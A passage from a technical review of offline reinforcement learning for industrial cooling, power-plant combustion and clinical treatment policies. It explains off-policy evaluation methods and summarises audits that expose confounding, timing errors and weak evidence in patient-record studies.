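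The comparison periods were chosen for their similar server loads, without random assignment or regular alternation. The 21% figure compares 24 hours in November with seven and a half hours in May. A longer test ran the policy on four units for two weeks in June, then the old controllers for two weeks in July. The policy was more efficient at every server load, but because the controllers were switched only once, anything else that changed at the start of July could have contributed to the difference.

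Zhan and colleagues also built a test room with 22 servers, where they could try other methods safely. CQL saved energy there but did not reliably keep the air below the 22 °C limit.

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites the 14–21% result but notes that classical gradient-based optimisation is absent from research on data-centre cooling. A saving over hand-tuned controllers therefore does not show that the plant needed reinforcement learning. Using a linear model, Lazic and colleagues already achieved part of what more complicated methods promise.

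### Coal-fired power stations

Zhan had earlier led a project on combustion in coal-fired power stations. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) estimate in *DeepThermal* that raising the efficiency of a 600-megawatt unit by 0.5% saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. They trained on one to two years of logs, usually one to two million records, and left out older data because the equipment had changed. Some parts of the furnace are too hot for sensors, so the recorded state is incomplete.

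The method trains a policy on both real records and predictions from a learned simulator. It adds small random errors to the simulator's input and discards a prediction if the output changes too much. It keeps the remaining predictions but reduces the reward r of those that are rare in the logs:

r ← r / (1 + κ · (l − p)) if p < l

Here p measures how common a state-action pair is, l is a threshold and κ sets the strength of the penalty. When κ is 5, a pair that is 0.2 below the threshold keeps half its reward. The method also limits the expected total cost of violating load, pressure and temperature requirements.

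The researchers report deploying the policy at four power stations in China. It displayed recommended settings, and operators adjusted the furnace controls by hand, so they could refuse a recommendation that looked dangerous. In six tests at two of the stations, each lasting one to two hours, the peak gain in efficiency over the starting value ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points. The largest gain was from 93.34% to 93.99%.

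Taking the highest value in each test exaggerates the gain if efficiency fluctuates even without the advice. The tests also had no parallel period under the old settings, so changes in the coal or extra attention from the operators could explain part of the rise. Zhan and colleagues say that operation remained safe but give no count of violations. The tests support the claim that operators can use such advice for an hour or two, but are too short to show a lasting gain.

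### Data quality and quantity

Researchers can rarely vary the training data in live plants. In *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) varied the data used to train heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) controllers for two simulated buildings, one with homes and offices and the other a small data centre. One data set contained everything a controller had tried while learning. The other came from the finished controller, with small random changes in 10% of its decisions.

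Algorithms with and without conservatism both learned good policies from the varied data. With the finished controller's data, CQL and two other conservative methods still did well, but the algorithms without conservatism did much worse. The finished controller's good decisions did not make up for the narrow coverage of its data, much as at the commercial cooling sites.

In the simulated data centre, CQL learned its best policies when the data included some imperfect decisions, which the researchers created by adding small random changes to 20% of an expert controller's decisions or larger ones to 10%. More disturbance degraded the data too much. The researchers picked the best version of each policy by running the versions in the simulator, an advantage they would not have at a real plant.

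Wang and colleagues also report that, with suitable data, offline methods needed as little as a tenth as much data as ordinary off-policy methods to produce an equivalent controller. But their main data sets had three million steps, which is about 57 years of operation at the simulated data centre's six decisions an hour. Even a tenth of that would be several times longer than the logs from the Chinese server rooms.

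Their results also show why a plant should report energy use and violations separately. In the building with homes and offices, a controller that used only current measurements earned a higher reward than the fixed rules in a test with unfamiliar weather. But it used more power and let temperatures leave the target range 46% of the time, compared with 35% under the fixed rules. When the controller was also given past measurements, it used less power and had fewer violations than the fixed rules.

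### How far the plant results carry

The people who build these systems also run the tests and report the results. DeepMind, Google and Trane staff wrote the study of the commercial sites, and a company that supported the Chinese data-centre experiments also funded the research and employed some of its authors. This does not make the measurements wrong, but outside engineers with the raw meter data could check how the choice of hours affects the reported savings.

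Companies also have little reason to publish a failed pilot. Suppose ten plants try a policy that makes no difference, and the measured saving at each varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the best of the ten will show a saving of about 7.7%. If only that plant publishes, readers see a success. Three months of daily alternation reduces the role of chance far more than an afternoon's test does, but even a good trial at one site is weak evidence of how often other plants would succeed.

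Success in a plant is also weaker evidence for success in medicine than one might expect from the shared algorithms. A server room usually warms slowly enough for an operator to restore the old settings, and an energy meter gives a result every few minutes. Clinicians can take over from a dosing policy, but they cannot withdraw a drug that has already entered the blood or reverse an organ injury by returning to the previous dose. If they alternated two policies daily in the same patient, they could not tell which one was responsible for the patient's survival.

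## Patient records

Few medical studies can test a learned policy on patients, so most use past records both to learn the policy and to estimate how well it would have done.

### Turning charts into a decision problem

The best-known example is the AI Clinician for sepsis, which Komorowski and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They developed it on about 17,000 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III and tested it on about 79,000 from a second American database. Each patient's data covered up to three days around the onset of sepsis, which they split into four-hour steps. They described the patient at each step with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and lactate. A clustering program sorted these descriptions into 750 groups, which became the states.

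Each action combined the amount of fluid given in a four-hour period with the highest vasopressor dose in that period. Komorowski and colleagues split each into five levels, one for none and four for increasing amounts, which gave 25 combinations. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise. They counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment, then used a planning algorithm to find the treatment with the highest expected reward in each state.

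Each of these steps loses information. If blood pressure falls and a clinician raises the dose within the same four hours, the summary may not show which came first. The top dose level has no upper limit, so advice to use it does not specify a dose. Shorter time intervals preserve the order of events but make the sequence longer. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a study by Prasad and colleagues with a decision every ten minutes about whether a patient should stay on a ventilator. Three days then contain 432 decisions, compared with 18 at four-hour intervals.

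Slow treatments also make it hard to tell which decision caused an outcome. *DeepEN* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets targets for calories, protein and water in tube feeding every four hours. Each target has four levels, which makes 64 combinations, but the policy can choose only among the 51 that appear in the records. Part of the reward depends on blood sodium 12 to 24 hours after the decision. By then clinicians have made several more feeding decisions that also affect the sodium level.

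Komorowski and colleagues trained 500 candidate policies and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value. They reported that its treatments had a reliably higher average value than the clinicians', and that mortality in the second database was lowest among patients whose doses matched its advice. These 2018 findings were based only on patient records. Other researchers later disputed how such sepsis studies score their policies, and the AI Clinician has since been tested at the bedside.

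Researchers soon applied the same design to other treatments. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Peine and colleagues, 2021) describes VentAI, a system for ventilator settings. Its developers used 11,943 periods of ventilation, again in four-hour steps. VentAI had an estimated return of 83.3, against 51.1 for physicians. Both returns are in units of the study's own reward, and nobody had used the policy to ventilate a patient.

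### Reweighting patients whose care matched

Importance sampling estimates a policy's value from patients who happened to receive the treatments it would have chosen. Each patient i gets a weight

wᵢ = π(a₁ | s₁)/β(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_H | s_H)/β(a_H | s_H)

where π is the new policy, β is the behaviour policy and H is the number of decisions. The estimate is the average of wᵢGᵢ, where Gᵢ is the patient's total reward. Suppose the policy always gives dose 3 and clinicians give it half the time. For a single decision, patients on dose 3 count double, standing in for those who received something else, and the others count for nothing.

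Over 18 decisions, only patients whose care matched every time count, and each of them counts 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times. The probability of a complete match is 0.5¹⁸, so a database of 20,000 patients has an expected 0.08 matches. More than nine in ten such databases would contain none. The number depends heavily on how often clinicians agree with the policy:

| Chance that clinicians choose the policy's action at each decision | Expected complete matches among 20,000 patients |
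|---|---|
| 90% | about 3,000 |
| 70% | 33 |
| 50% | 0.08 |

The table treats decisions as independent. In practice, the record of a stable patient who needs no vasopressor may match the policy at every step, while the record of a patient whose condition keeps changing rarely does. There will be more matches than the table shows, but researchers will learn least from them about the patients whose dose is hardest to choose.

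Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate within the range of outcomes that patients had and makes it less erratic, but adds some bias. It does not help much when one patient has nearly all the weight, because the estimate is then close to that patient's outcome. The weights also depend on β, which researchers have to estimate. If their estimate is 10% too low at each of 18 decisions, the weight is 6.7 times its correct value.

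The effective sample size shows how many equally weighted patients would be about as informative as the weighted ones:

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

A thousand patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 1,000. If one patient has a weight of 100 and 900 others have weights of 0.1 each, the effective sample size is 3.6. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* recommends reporting this number with every off-policy estimate, because the results of a study of thousands of patients may depend mostly on a handful of them.

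*Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* (Chun, 2026) shows how hard it is to compare policies using real patient records. The data cover 54,551 stays with an average of 103 hourly decisions each. Even if clinicians agreed with a policy on 95% of decisions, only about 0.5% of stays of that length would match it throughout. Chun evaluated behaviour cloning, CQL and BCQ with weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation. The estimates varied widely and their confidence intervals overlapped, so Chun could not establish which of the three policies was best, even with one of the largest public collections of intensive-care records.

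### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the need for complete matches by learning the Q-values of the policy under test. Each round fits a new function to the records:

Qₖ₊₁ = the function f that minimises the average of (r + γQₖ(s′, π(s′)) − f(s, a))²

The method differs from Q-learning only in its target, which uses the action the tested policy would take next, π(s′), instead of the action with the highest value. Suppose a patient received dose 2 with no immediate reward, and four hours later the policy would give dose 3, which has a current estimate of 0.50. With γ = 0.99, the target for dose 2 is 0.495, whatever dose the clinician gave next. After many rounds, researchers estimate the policy's value by averaging the Q-values of its first actions.

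Fitted Q-evaluation uses every recorded decision, including those for patients whose later care departed from the policy. But if the dose the policy would choose next was rarely given in that state, its estimated value may be wrong, and the update carries the error back to earlier states, just as it does in training. In importance sampling, a sharp drop in the effective sample size shows that few records match the policy, whereas fitted Q-evaluation returns an estimate that may look precise even where there are no relevant records.

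In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Tang and Wiens compared four methods for scoring candidate policies: weighted importance sampling, a learned model of the patient, fitted Q-evaluation and a weighted doubly robust method, which corrects fitted Q-values with reweighted outcomes. They used a sepsis simulator so they could check each method's rankings against the policies' true performance. Fitted Q-evaluation gave the best rankings most consistently. It also took a lot of computation because it requires fitting a new Q-function for every candidate, so they proposed first discarding weak candidates with a method that needs less computation.

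Many medical studies now rely on fitted Q-evaluation. This comparison supports using it to choose among policies, but gives less support to claims about how many lives a policy would save. A method that overrates every policy by the same amount still ranks them correctly, but it can make them all look better than the clinicians.

Different methods can also disagree about the same policy. Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, scored one policy in three ways on the same test patients:

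| Scoring method | Learned policy | Clinicians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 9.18 | 8.60 | 0.58 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 18.42 | 17.76 | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.80 | 17.50 | 0.30 |

All three methods estimate a higher value for the learned policy than for the clinicians. The clinicians' value should be easy to estimate because their patients' outcomes are on record, but the estimates of it differ by about 9 points, which is 14 times the largest estimated gain from the learned policy. If the methods use different scales, only the gains are comparable, and the largest is still more than twice the smallest.

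Some studies convert a policy's estimated value into a death rate. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* sorts patients into 20 groups by expected return and calculates the survival rate in each group. Tan and colleagues likewise calibrated returns against outcomes in more than 11,000 patients, and estimated mortality at 18.8% under their feeding policy and 22.8% under clinicians. The calibration uses patients whom clinicians treated, so it cannot be used to check whether the new policy's estimated value is right. If a value of 8 corresponds to 24% mortality and a value of 9 to 20%, then estimating a policy's value at 9 when it is really 8 would understate its mortality by four percentage points.

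A good calibration curve mainly shows that the Q-function can predict which patients are at risk. In *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, which tested on 15,835 operations, kidney injuries were less common when the physicians' treatments had higher estimated returns. This pattern could appear even if the choice of treatment made no difference, because healthier patients could have both higher estimated returns and fewer injuries. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses digital twins to verify a ventilator policy. The verification is then subject to errors in the simulated patients instead of errors in a fitted Q-function.

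### Insulin after heart surgery

GLUCOSE is a policy that recommends hourly insulin doses on the first day after heart surgery, when blood sugar often rises too high and too much insulin can push it dangerously low. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained it on 5,228 patients from one Boston hospital and tested it on 920 other patients from that hospital and 649 from a database of 208 American hospitals. They combined conservative Q-learning (CQL) with a network that estimates the whole distribution of returns, because an average can hide rare episodes of low blood sugar. The policy can recommend at most 10 units an hour.

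Conservative methods tend to repeat common treatment choices, including poor ones. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* counters this by sampling rare treatments more often during training. In the earlier CQL example, if dose 5's share rose from 5% to 25%, the amount deducted from its value would fall from 0.9 to 0.1. But the deduction shrinks without any new evidence, because the extra samples repeat the same few patients. Desman and colleagues instead gave more weight to courses of treatment with high returns, though some of those patients might have done well on any dose.

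Desman and colleagues trained 200 models and chose the one with the best lower confidence bound under fitted Q-evaluation on the 920 test patients. The chosen model, GLUCOSE, had an estimated value of 0.0 on those patients, against −1.29 for clinicians. Because the same patients were used to choose the model, the external cohort gives a fairer comparison. GLUCOSE scored −0.63 in that cohort and clinicians scored −1.02, a gain of 0.39 instead of 1.29. The external cohort was selective too, because it excluded 4,838 patients whose medication records were too unclear to use.

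These numbers depend on how the study defines reward. The reward is highest, at 0.2 an hour, for blood sugar between 140 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, and falls steadily to −1 at 70. A patient who stays at 105 therefore scores −0.4 an hour, although the study counts anything from 70 to 180 as good control. A policy can gain 0.6 an hour by letting blood sugar rise from 105 to 150, without increasing the time in good control. GLUCOSE recommended less insulin than clinicians gave at levels below 180. That fits guidelines for critically ill patients and may prevent dangerous lows, but the gain in return does not measure improvement in patient outcomes.

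The recommended dose matched the clinicians' dose 27.3% of the time in the internal test and 20.3% in the external one. If the doses matched with 27.3% probability in each of 24 independent hours, the chance of a match in all 24 would be about 3 in 100 trillion, so importance sampling would have been useless. Low agreement shows how much of the score depends on fitted values for care that patients did not receive, though it is not a fault in itself.

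Desman and colleagues also asked two endocrinologists to choose doses for 20 of the patients, using the whole record, including later blood sugar. In the internal cases, GLUCOSE's doses differed from the endocrinologists' by an average of 0.90 units an hour, compared with 1.97 for the treating clinicians' doses. In the external cases, the average differences were 1.90 and 2.24. Two intensivists who did not know the source of each regimen rated GLUCOSE's recommendations as at least as safe, effective and acceptable as the human ones. These results make it less likely that the policy gives absurd advice, but 20 patients are too few to reveal a rare dangerous dose.

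Patients whose total daily insulin was closest to the recommended total spent the most time in the target range. Almost any sensible insulin rule would produce this pattern, so it is weak evidence that following the recommendations helps. Such a rule recommends more insulin than the patient received when blood sugar is high, and less when it is low. Patients with steady blood sugar spend much of their time in range and need few corrections, so their doses end up close to the recommended ones.

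### Ventilator settings and the problem of resemblance

VentPilot recommends ventilator settings, taking intensivists' preferences into account, and appeared in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on 1 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), Lee and colleagues developed it by offline reinforcement learning on data from 3,002 adults and validated it on 283 at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. Patients whose care was closer to its recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo, after weighting to make the patients more comparable. In a separate result, measured in units of the study's reward, fitted Q-evaluation also favoured VentPilot over clinicians.

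Ventilator-free days are usually the number of days out of 28 that a patient is alive and off the ventilator, with zero for patients who die. If survivors average 20 such days, a difference of five days corresponds to 25 percentage points of mortality. An effect that large from adjusting ventilator settings would be remarkable, but a difference in how ill two groups of patients are could easily produce it. Nonalgorithmic, written by Azra Bihorac, whose group works on such methods, points out that agreement may be more common in patients who are easier to manage, and that weighting corrects only for differences that were recorded.

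In a hypothetical example, half of the patients have an easy course and 95% of them survive. The other half have a hard course and 70% survive. Ventilator settings make no difference to survival in either group. Clinicians' choices match the policy's advice in 60% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones. Survival is then 89% among patients whose care matched the advice and 78% among the rest. The policy appears to save lives only because clinicians' choices matched its advice more often in easy cases.

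Tan and colleagues tried to rule out one version of this problem by repeating their analysis with a random policy. Departing from DeepEN's advice was associated with higher mortality, while departing from random advice was not. This shows that DeepEN's recommendations carry information about patients, but the test cannot distinguish advice that helps patients from advice that resembles what clinicians do when patients are already recovering. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, a study of herbal prescriptions, likewise warns that patients whose care matched its policy may also have been better managed in other ways.

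Researchers can calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be. *ABC’S of AI* discusses OVISS, a 2025 study of when to start vasopressin, another drug that raises blood pressure, in more than 14,000 patients with septic shock. OVISS projected that the odds of death would have been 19% lower if its model had guided the timing, an odds ratio of 0.81. For a common outcome, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio, here 0.90, and its inverse is 1.11. The E-value is then

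1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46

An unrecorded sign of illness could therefore account for the whole projected benefit if, after adjusting for everything in the record, it were associated with both the treatment and death by a risk ratio of 1.46. In intensive care, how a patient looks at the bedside might well be associated that strongly with both.

### Finding treatments to avoid

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues asked a narrower question in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021). Instead of looking for the best treatment, they looked for treatments likely to lead to a dead end, building on the secure-exploration rule. They applied the method to sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, with four-hour steps and 25 treatments as in the AI Clinician. One neural network summarised each patient's history, and two others learned Q_D, the value function behind that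 rule, and a counterpart for recovery, Q_R:

| Value function | Reward at the end of the stay | Meaning of the optimal value |
|---|---|---|
| Q_D | −1 for death, 0 for recovery | Minus the lowest achievable probability of death |
| Q_R | 0 for death, +1 for recovery | The highest achievable probability of recovery |

Q_R is also undiscounted, so with perfect estimates it would equal 1 + Q_D, and the two would carry the same information. For example, a treatment with a Q_D of −0.8 should have a Q_R of 0.2. Because the networks learn separately, their estimates can disagree. If Q_R comes out at 0.7 instead, at least one estimate is wrong. Fatemi and colleagues raise a flag only when both values cross a threshold. A low value for one treatment suggests avoiding it, while low values for all treatments suggest the patient is at or near a dead end.

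"Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments" concludes that the sepsis records contain dead ends, states from which no treatment can prevent death, and that clinicians sometimes gave treatments its method rates as too likely to lead to one. The method raised more flags for patients who died than for survivors. A useful warning should show this pattern, but a network that only recognised severe illness would show it too.

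Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) made the method sensitive to risk in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their version estimates the distribution of returns, adds a CQL penalty, and evaluates a treatment by its conditional value at risk instead of its average return. They report that it gives warnings 10 hours earlier on average than the original method and makes 20% more detections.

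Part of such a gain can come from a more sensitive alarm. If death scores −1 and recovery scores 0, and the estimated distribution is exact, averaging over the worst half of outcomes doubles any risk of death up to 50%. A treatment with a 10% chance of death would score −0.2, and one with a 30% chance −0.6. A more sensitive threshold on the ordinary value would also give earlier warnings. Earlier warnings are an improvement only if the alarm does not flag too many patients who survive.

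Naming treatments to avoid requires less evidence than naming the best one. To show that one of 25 treatments is the best, researchers must compare it with all 24 others, including those with only six recorded cases. To reject a treatment, they need only show that it is worse than one alternative. If 50% of 400 patients died after one dose and 20% of 3,000 comparable patients died after the usual dose, the first dose is a poor choice however well the rare doses work. In real records, the two groups may not be comparable, for example if clinicians reserved the first dose for the sickest patients.

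The advantage is smaller for states, because calling a state a dead end implies that every treatment fails there, including those nobody tried. Some patients also die after their families and clinicians agree to stop life support. If the record omits that decision, the data show similar patients dying whatever drugs they received, and the algorithm may flag the state as a dead end for a later patient whose clinicians would have continued treatment.

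## Audits of patient-record studies

In an audit, researchers return to the records and methods behind a claimed improvement and check whether it holds under a different reward, a different ordering of events, or a stricter scoring method. An early warning, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) by Gottesman and colleagues, explained how a poor summary of the patient's history, unstable estimates and confounding can make a policy's estimated value misleading. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined the treatments the AI Clinician proposed for individual patients instead of its average score. More recent audits have measured how large such problems can be.

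### A stroke registry and its reward

In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained policies to choose drugs that prevent blood clots after an ischaemic stroke, in which a clot cuts off blood to part of the brain. The data covered 44,894 patients admitted to 20 South Korean hospitals after guidelines changed in 2018. For each patient, a policy chose one of six drug strategies in the acute phase and again at discharge. The outcome was the patient's disability after three months on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

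Using the same reward for each, Rhee first compared five families of algorithms: CQL, BCQ, IQL, behaviour cloning and Decision Transformer, a network that generates actions to match a requested return. None showed a reliable gain over the physicians. Rhee also designed 14 rewards and tested the most important ones with CQL alone.

The standard final reward was minus one sixth of the disability score, with a further 0.3 subtracted for death and 0.1 added for a score of 0 or 1. With this reward, fitted Q-evaluation estimated that the policy outperformed the physicians by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). Rhee then subtracted 0.2 from the reward for patients whose neurological condition worsened markedly within 72 hours. The apparent gain rose to 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002, which many readers would take as strong evidence.

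But a patient's disability after three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Rhee fitted a model that predicted the score from information available before treatment, and it explained 70% of the variation. The corrected reward counts only the difference from that prediction:

r = −(score − predicted score) / 6

Suppose two patients both end with a score of 3, so the standard reward is −0.5 for each. If the model predicted 4 for the first and 2 for the second, their corrected rewards are +0.17 and −0.17. When Rhee corrected both the final outcome and the penalty for early worsening this way, the gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). In 35,744 patients with a one-year follow-up, correcting the outcome reduced an apparent gain of 0.0133 to −0.0004.

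Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding. The reward partly reflects how ill patients were at the start, and the evaluation wrongly attributes some of this to treatment. Both policies start with the same patients, so in an exact evaluation, subtracting a prediction made before treatment would change both average scores by the same amount and leave the difference between them unchanged. The fall in the estimate therefore suggests that fitted Q-evaluation had not fully adjusted for severity. One possible reason is that the prediction used 743 baseline features, while the policy's state had only 421. The corrected reward also drops the extra deduction for death and the bonus for a good recovery, which may explain part of the change.

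The original gain of 0.0101 was tiny in any case. One point on the disability scale equals 0.167 in these units, so the gain was about 0.06 points. Rhee takes a full point as the smallest difference that matters to patients.

### The two-by-two experiment and the E-value

To find out which part of the reward produced the gain, Rhee corrected the final outcome and the penalty for early worsening separately and together. The estimated gains over physicians were:

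| Final outcome | Original penalty | Corrected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.0101 | about +0.006 |
| Corrected | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

The approximate figure follows from the average effects Rhee reports. Correcting only the final outcome lowers the estimate by 0.0167, which is 218.6% of the net fall from 0.0101 to 0.0025. Correcting the penalty as well raises it by 0.0090, a change that could be due to chance (p = 0.279).

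The 218.6% figure depends on the order of the corrections. If the penalty is applied first, correcting the final outcome accounts for a little under half of the net fall. In either order, correcting the final outcome lowers the estimated gain, by 0.0101 on average (p = 0.001). The p-values are probably too small, because the tests treat evaluations that share most of their patients as independent. Each estimate averages 15 of these evaluations, from five splits of the data and three random seeds.

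Rhee also calculated an E-value, the measure that the previous section applied to OVISS, and got 18.37 for the gain of 0.0101. An E-value measures how strong an unrecorded cause of both treatment and outcome would have to be to explain a result, and 18.37 would normally mean implausibly strong. The check did not cover stroke severity, which was recorded and distorted the estimate through the reward.

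The E-value of 18.37 is also less impressive than it looks, because Rhee obtained a risk ratio by dividing the gain by its standard error and taking the exponential. With this conversion, which Rhee describes as approximate and non-standard, a very small effect can have a large E-value if the estimate is precise enough. VanderWeele and Ding, who introduced the E-value, proposed a different conversion for continuous outcomes, based on the size of the effect relative to the standard deviation of scores. If disability scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a gain of 0.06 points has an E-value of about 1.2 by that method, so a weak hidden cause could explain it.

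### Reading a policy's value off its own Q-function

Some researchers skip fitted Q-evaluation and take a policy's value from the Q-function that trained it. Across about 450 training runs, Rhee found that this shortcut made gains look 5 to 131 times as large. A gain of 0.007 would appear as 0.035 to 0.9, on a scale where final rewards run from −1.3 to +0.1. Training favors actions whose values the Q-function overestimates, and the same overestimates then inflate the policy's estimated value. Rhee's main algorithm was CQL, so a conservative penalty does not seem to make the shortcut reliable.

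The size of the inflation depends on the data and the algorithm, and Rhee calls any extrapolation to other studies speculative. Rhee criticises three prominent studies, including the AI Clinician, for not reporting fitted Q-evaluation. But Rhee reports that two of them used weighted importance sampling and the third used matching, so the factor of 5 to 131 does not apply to their results.

Importance sampling was not a better option for the stroke registry. Its effective sample size was 0.21% of the patients, or about 94 people, even though each patient had only two decisions. One treatment made up 58.9% of prescriptions, and the rarest made up 1.7%.

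The audit itself is limited to one author and one registry, which covers specialist hospitals that already follow guidelines closely. More than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots, were already receiving the recommended type of drug, which leaves little for a policy to improve. Between the two decisions, 98.3% of the features describing a patient stayed the same, so the problem was hardly sequential. Intensive care, where a patient's condition changes by the hour, may offer more to learn.

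The correction may also remove some real benefit, because patients with a better prognosis may have received better treatment. Rhee estimates that it removes at most 27% of it. Allowing for this raises the gain with the corrected final outcome from 0.0033 to 0.0045, still under 0.03 points on the disability scale. Two analyses without reinforcement learning gave similar results. The correction removed 75% of the benefit estimated by a method that fits a separate outcome model for each treatment, and a direct comparison of 32,583 patients found no significant reduction in repeat strokes under any treatment.

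### Covariate balance in sepsis studies

Sepsis studies divide a stay into as many as 18 decisions, which makes it harder to adjust for differences between patients. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) applied a standard check from medical statistics to the AI Clinician's data and treatment categories.

Sicker patients tend to receive different treatment. Suppose 100 of 200 patients have high lactate, and clinicians give a high dose to 80 of them and to 20 of the other 100. High lactate is then four times as common as normal lactate in the high-dose group. To correct this, researchers weight each patient by one over the probability of the treatment that patient received. The 80 high-lactate patients count 1/0.8 times each and the 20 normal-lactate patients count 1/0.2 times each, so each set counts as 100 and lactate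 is balanced. If a model wrongly estimates the probabilities as 60% and 40%, the two sets count as 133 and 50, and the check detects the error from this imbalance.

Balance is necessary for a valid comparison but not sufficient. Spear and colleagues present the balance check partly as a test for hidden confounding, but it can miss a hidden cause that leaves every recorded variable balanced. In the confounding example from the theory section, patients on the two doses had the same recorded state but differed in how ill they were.

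The weights multiply over a sequence of decisions, as in importance sampling. If each treatment a patient received had a probability of 20%, the weight reaches 625 after four decisions. The number of possible treatment sequences also grows, leaving fewer patients per sequence. With 25 treatments to choose from at each decision, there are 390,625 possible sequences of four decisions, but sepsis cohorts from MIMIC-III contain fewer than 20,000 stays. For longer sequences, some of the variances Spear and colleagues tried to compute were too large for the computer to store.

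On test data, weighting improved the typical variable's balance for only the first two steps, or eight hours of care. When Spear and colleagues considered fluids alone, which reduced the number of treatments from 25 to five, weighting helped for four steps. Shortening the sequences sometimes extended the improvement by another step.

Researchers often cap extreme weights, but a cap can make this balance check meaningless. With a cap of 100, weights of 625 and 10,000 both become 100. Once every patient's weight has reached the cap, the result is the same as with no weighting. Dividing by the sum of the weights causes a similar problem when only one patient followed a given sequence, because that patient's weight divided by itself is always 1. In both cases, balance seems to stop getting worse even though the weighting no longer corrects anything.

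Spear and colleagues therefore leave two explanations open. The studies may be biased by a hidden cause or a poor model of how clinicians choose treatments, or the check may be too unstable to pass over so many steps, even with a correct model. The sepsis data cannot show which is right, because nobody knows the clinicians' true treatment probabilities. Running the same check in a simulator with a known behaviour policy would help, since a failure there could only come from the check. Until then, the audit removes one reason for confidence in the studies without estimating how large any bias is. Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the unstable weights, but it also requires the recorded state to contain every common cause of treatment and outcome.

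### Treatment effects that leak into the state

The AI Clinician's four-hour steps create another problem, because the state recorded for a step can include the effect of treatment given during that step. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 55 from 8:00 to 9:00. At 9:00 a clinician starts a high dose of vasopressor, and the pressure stays at 75 until noon. The four-hour average is 70. If researchers pair this average with the dose from the same four hours, the data show a clinician giving a high dose to a patient whose pressure was 70 rather than 55.

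*Off by a Beat* (Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, 2026) audits studies for this error. According to Emory University's announcement of the findings, *Time for an AI checkup* (2026), 80% of the sepsis papers the researchers examined had made the mistake, including earlier work of their own. In simulations based on clinical data, policies trained on mistimed records recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. These policies left mortality unchanged, while policies trained on correctly timed records reduced it by 8–10%. Because these results come from simulated patients, they show that timing can decide whether a policy works, but not how many lives a corrected policy would save.

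The error is hard to notice because researchers usually prepare their training and test data in the same way. A policy can then score well on test records that contain the same error but fail at the bedside, where nobody can know the average of the next four hours in advance.

The remedy is to pair each state with the treatment in the following period. The average from 8:00 to noon would go with the dose given between noon and 16:00. This stops the leak, but the state then omits anything that happens after noon and before the dose. If the pressure drops at 13:00 and the clinician responds at 13:10, the drop is a hidden cause of both the dose and the outcome. Shorter periods would reduce this problem.

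Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours, using the corrected pairing throughout. They note that Jeter and colleagues had already criticised four-hour steps for possibly missing rapid changes, but that nearly all later sepsis studies kept them. Sun and Tang trained BCQ policies on 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. A policy earned 100 points for survival and none for death, and the clinicians' value was 94.09. When training and test data had the same step length, the more stable of their two versions of BCQ gave these results:

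| Step length | Estimated value | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.82 | 93.47–97.90 | 48 |
| 2 hours | 95.16 | 92.64–97.11 | 81 |
| 4 hours | 94.92 | 92.53–96.73 | 162 |
| 8 hours | 94.06 | 92.00–95.71 | 306 |

The policy's estimated value is higher with shorter time steps, but the interval around every estimate includes the clinicians' value. Shorter steps represent the patient more faithfully but give weaker evidence about the policy, because there are more decisions to match, which reduces the effective sample size.

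The scores in these rows come from differently prepared data, so Sun and Tang also tested each policy on data with every step length. A policy that decides every four hours, for example, repeats its choice four times on hourly data. On one-hour and two-hour data, policies trained with shorter steps tended to do better. On four-hour data, the policies trained with one-, two- and four-hour steps had nearly equal scores of 94.87, 94.87 and 94.92. Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall, but they set the minimum acceptable sample sizes by hand. The learned policies also chose treatments in very different proportions from clinicians, which may limit their use.

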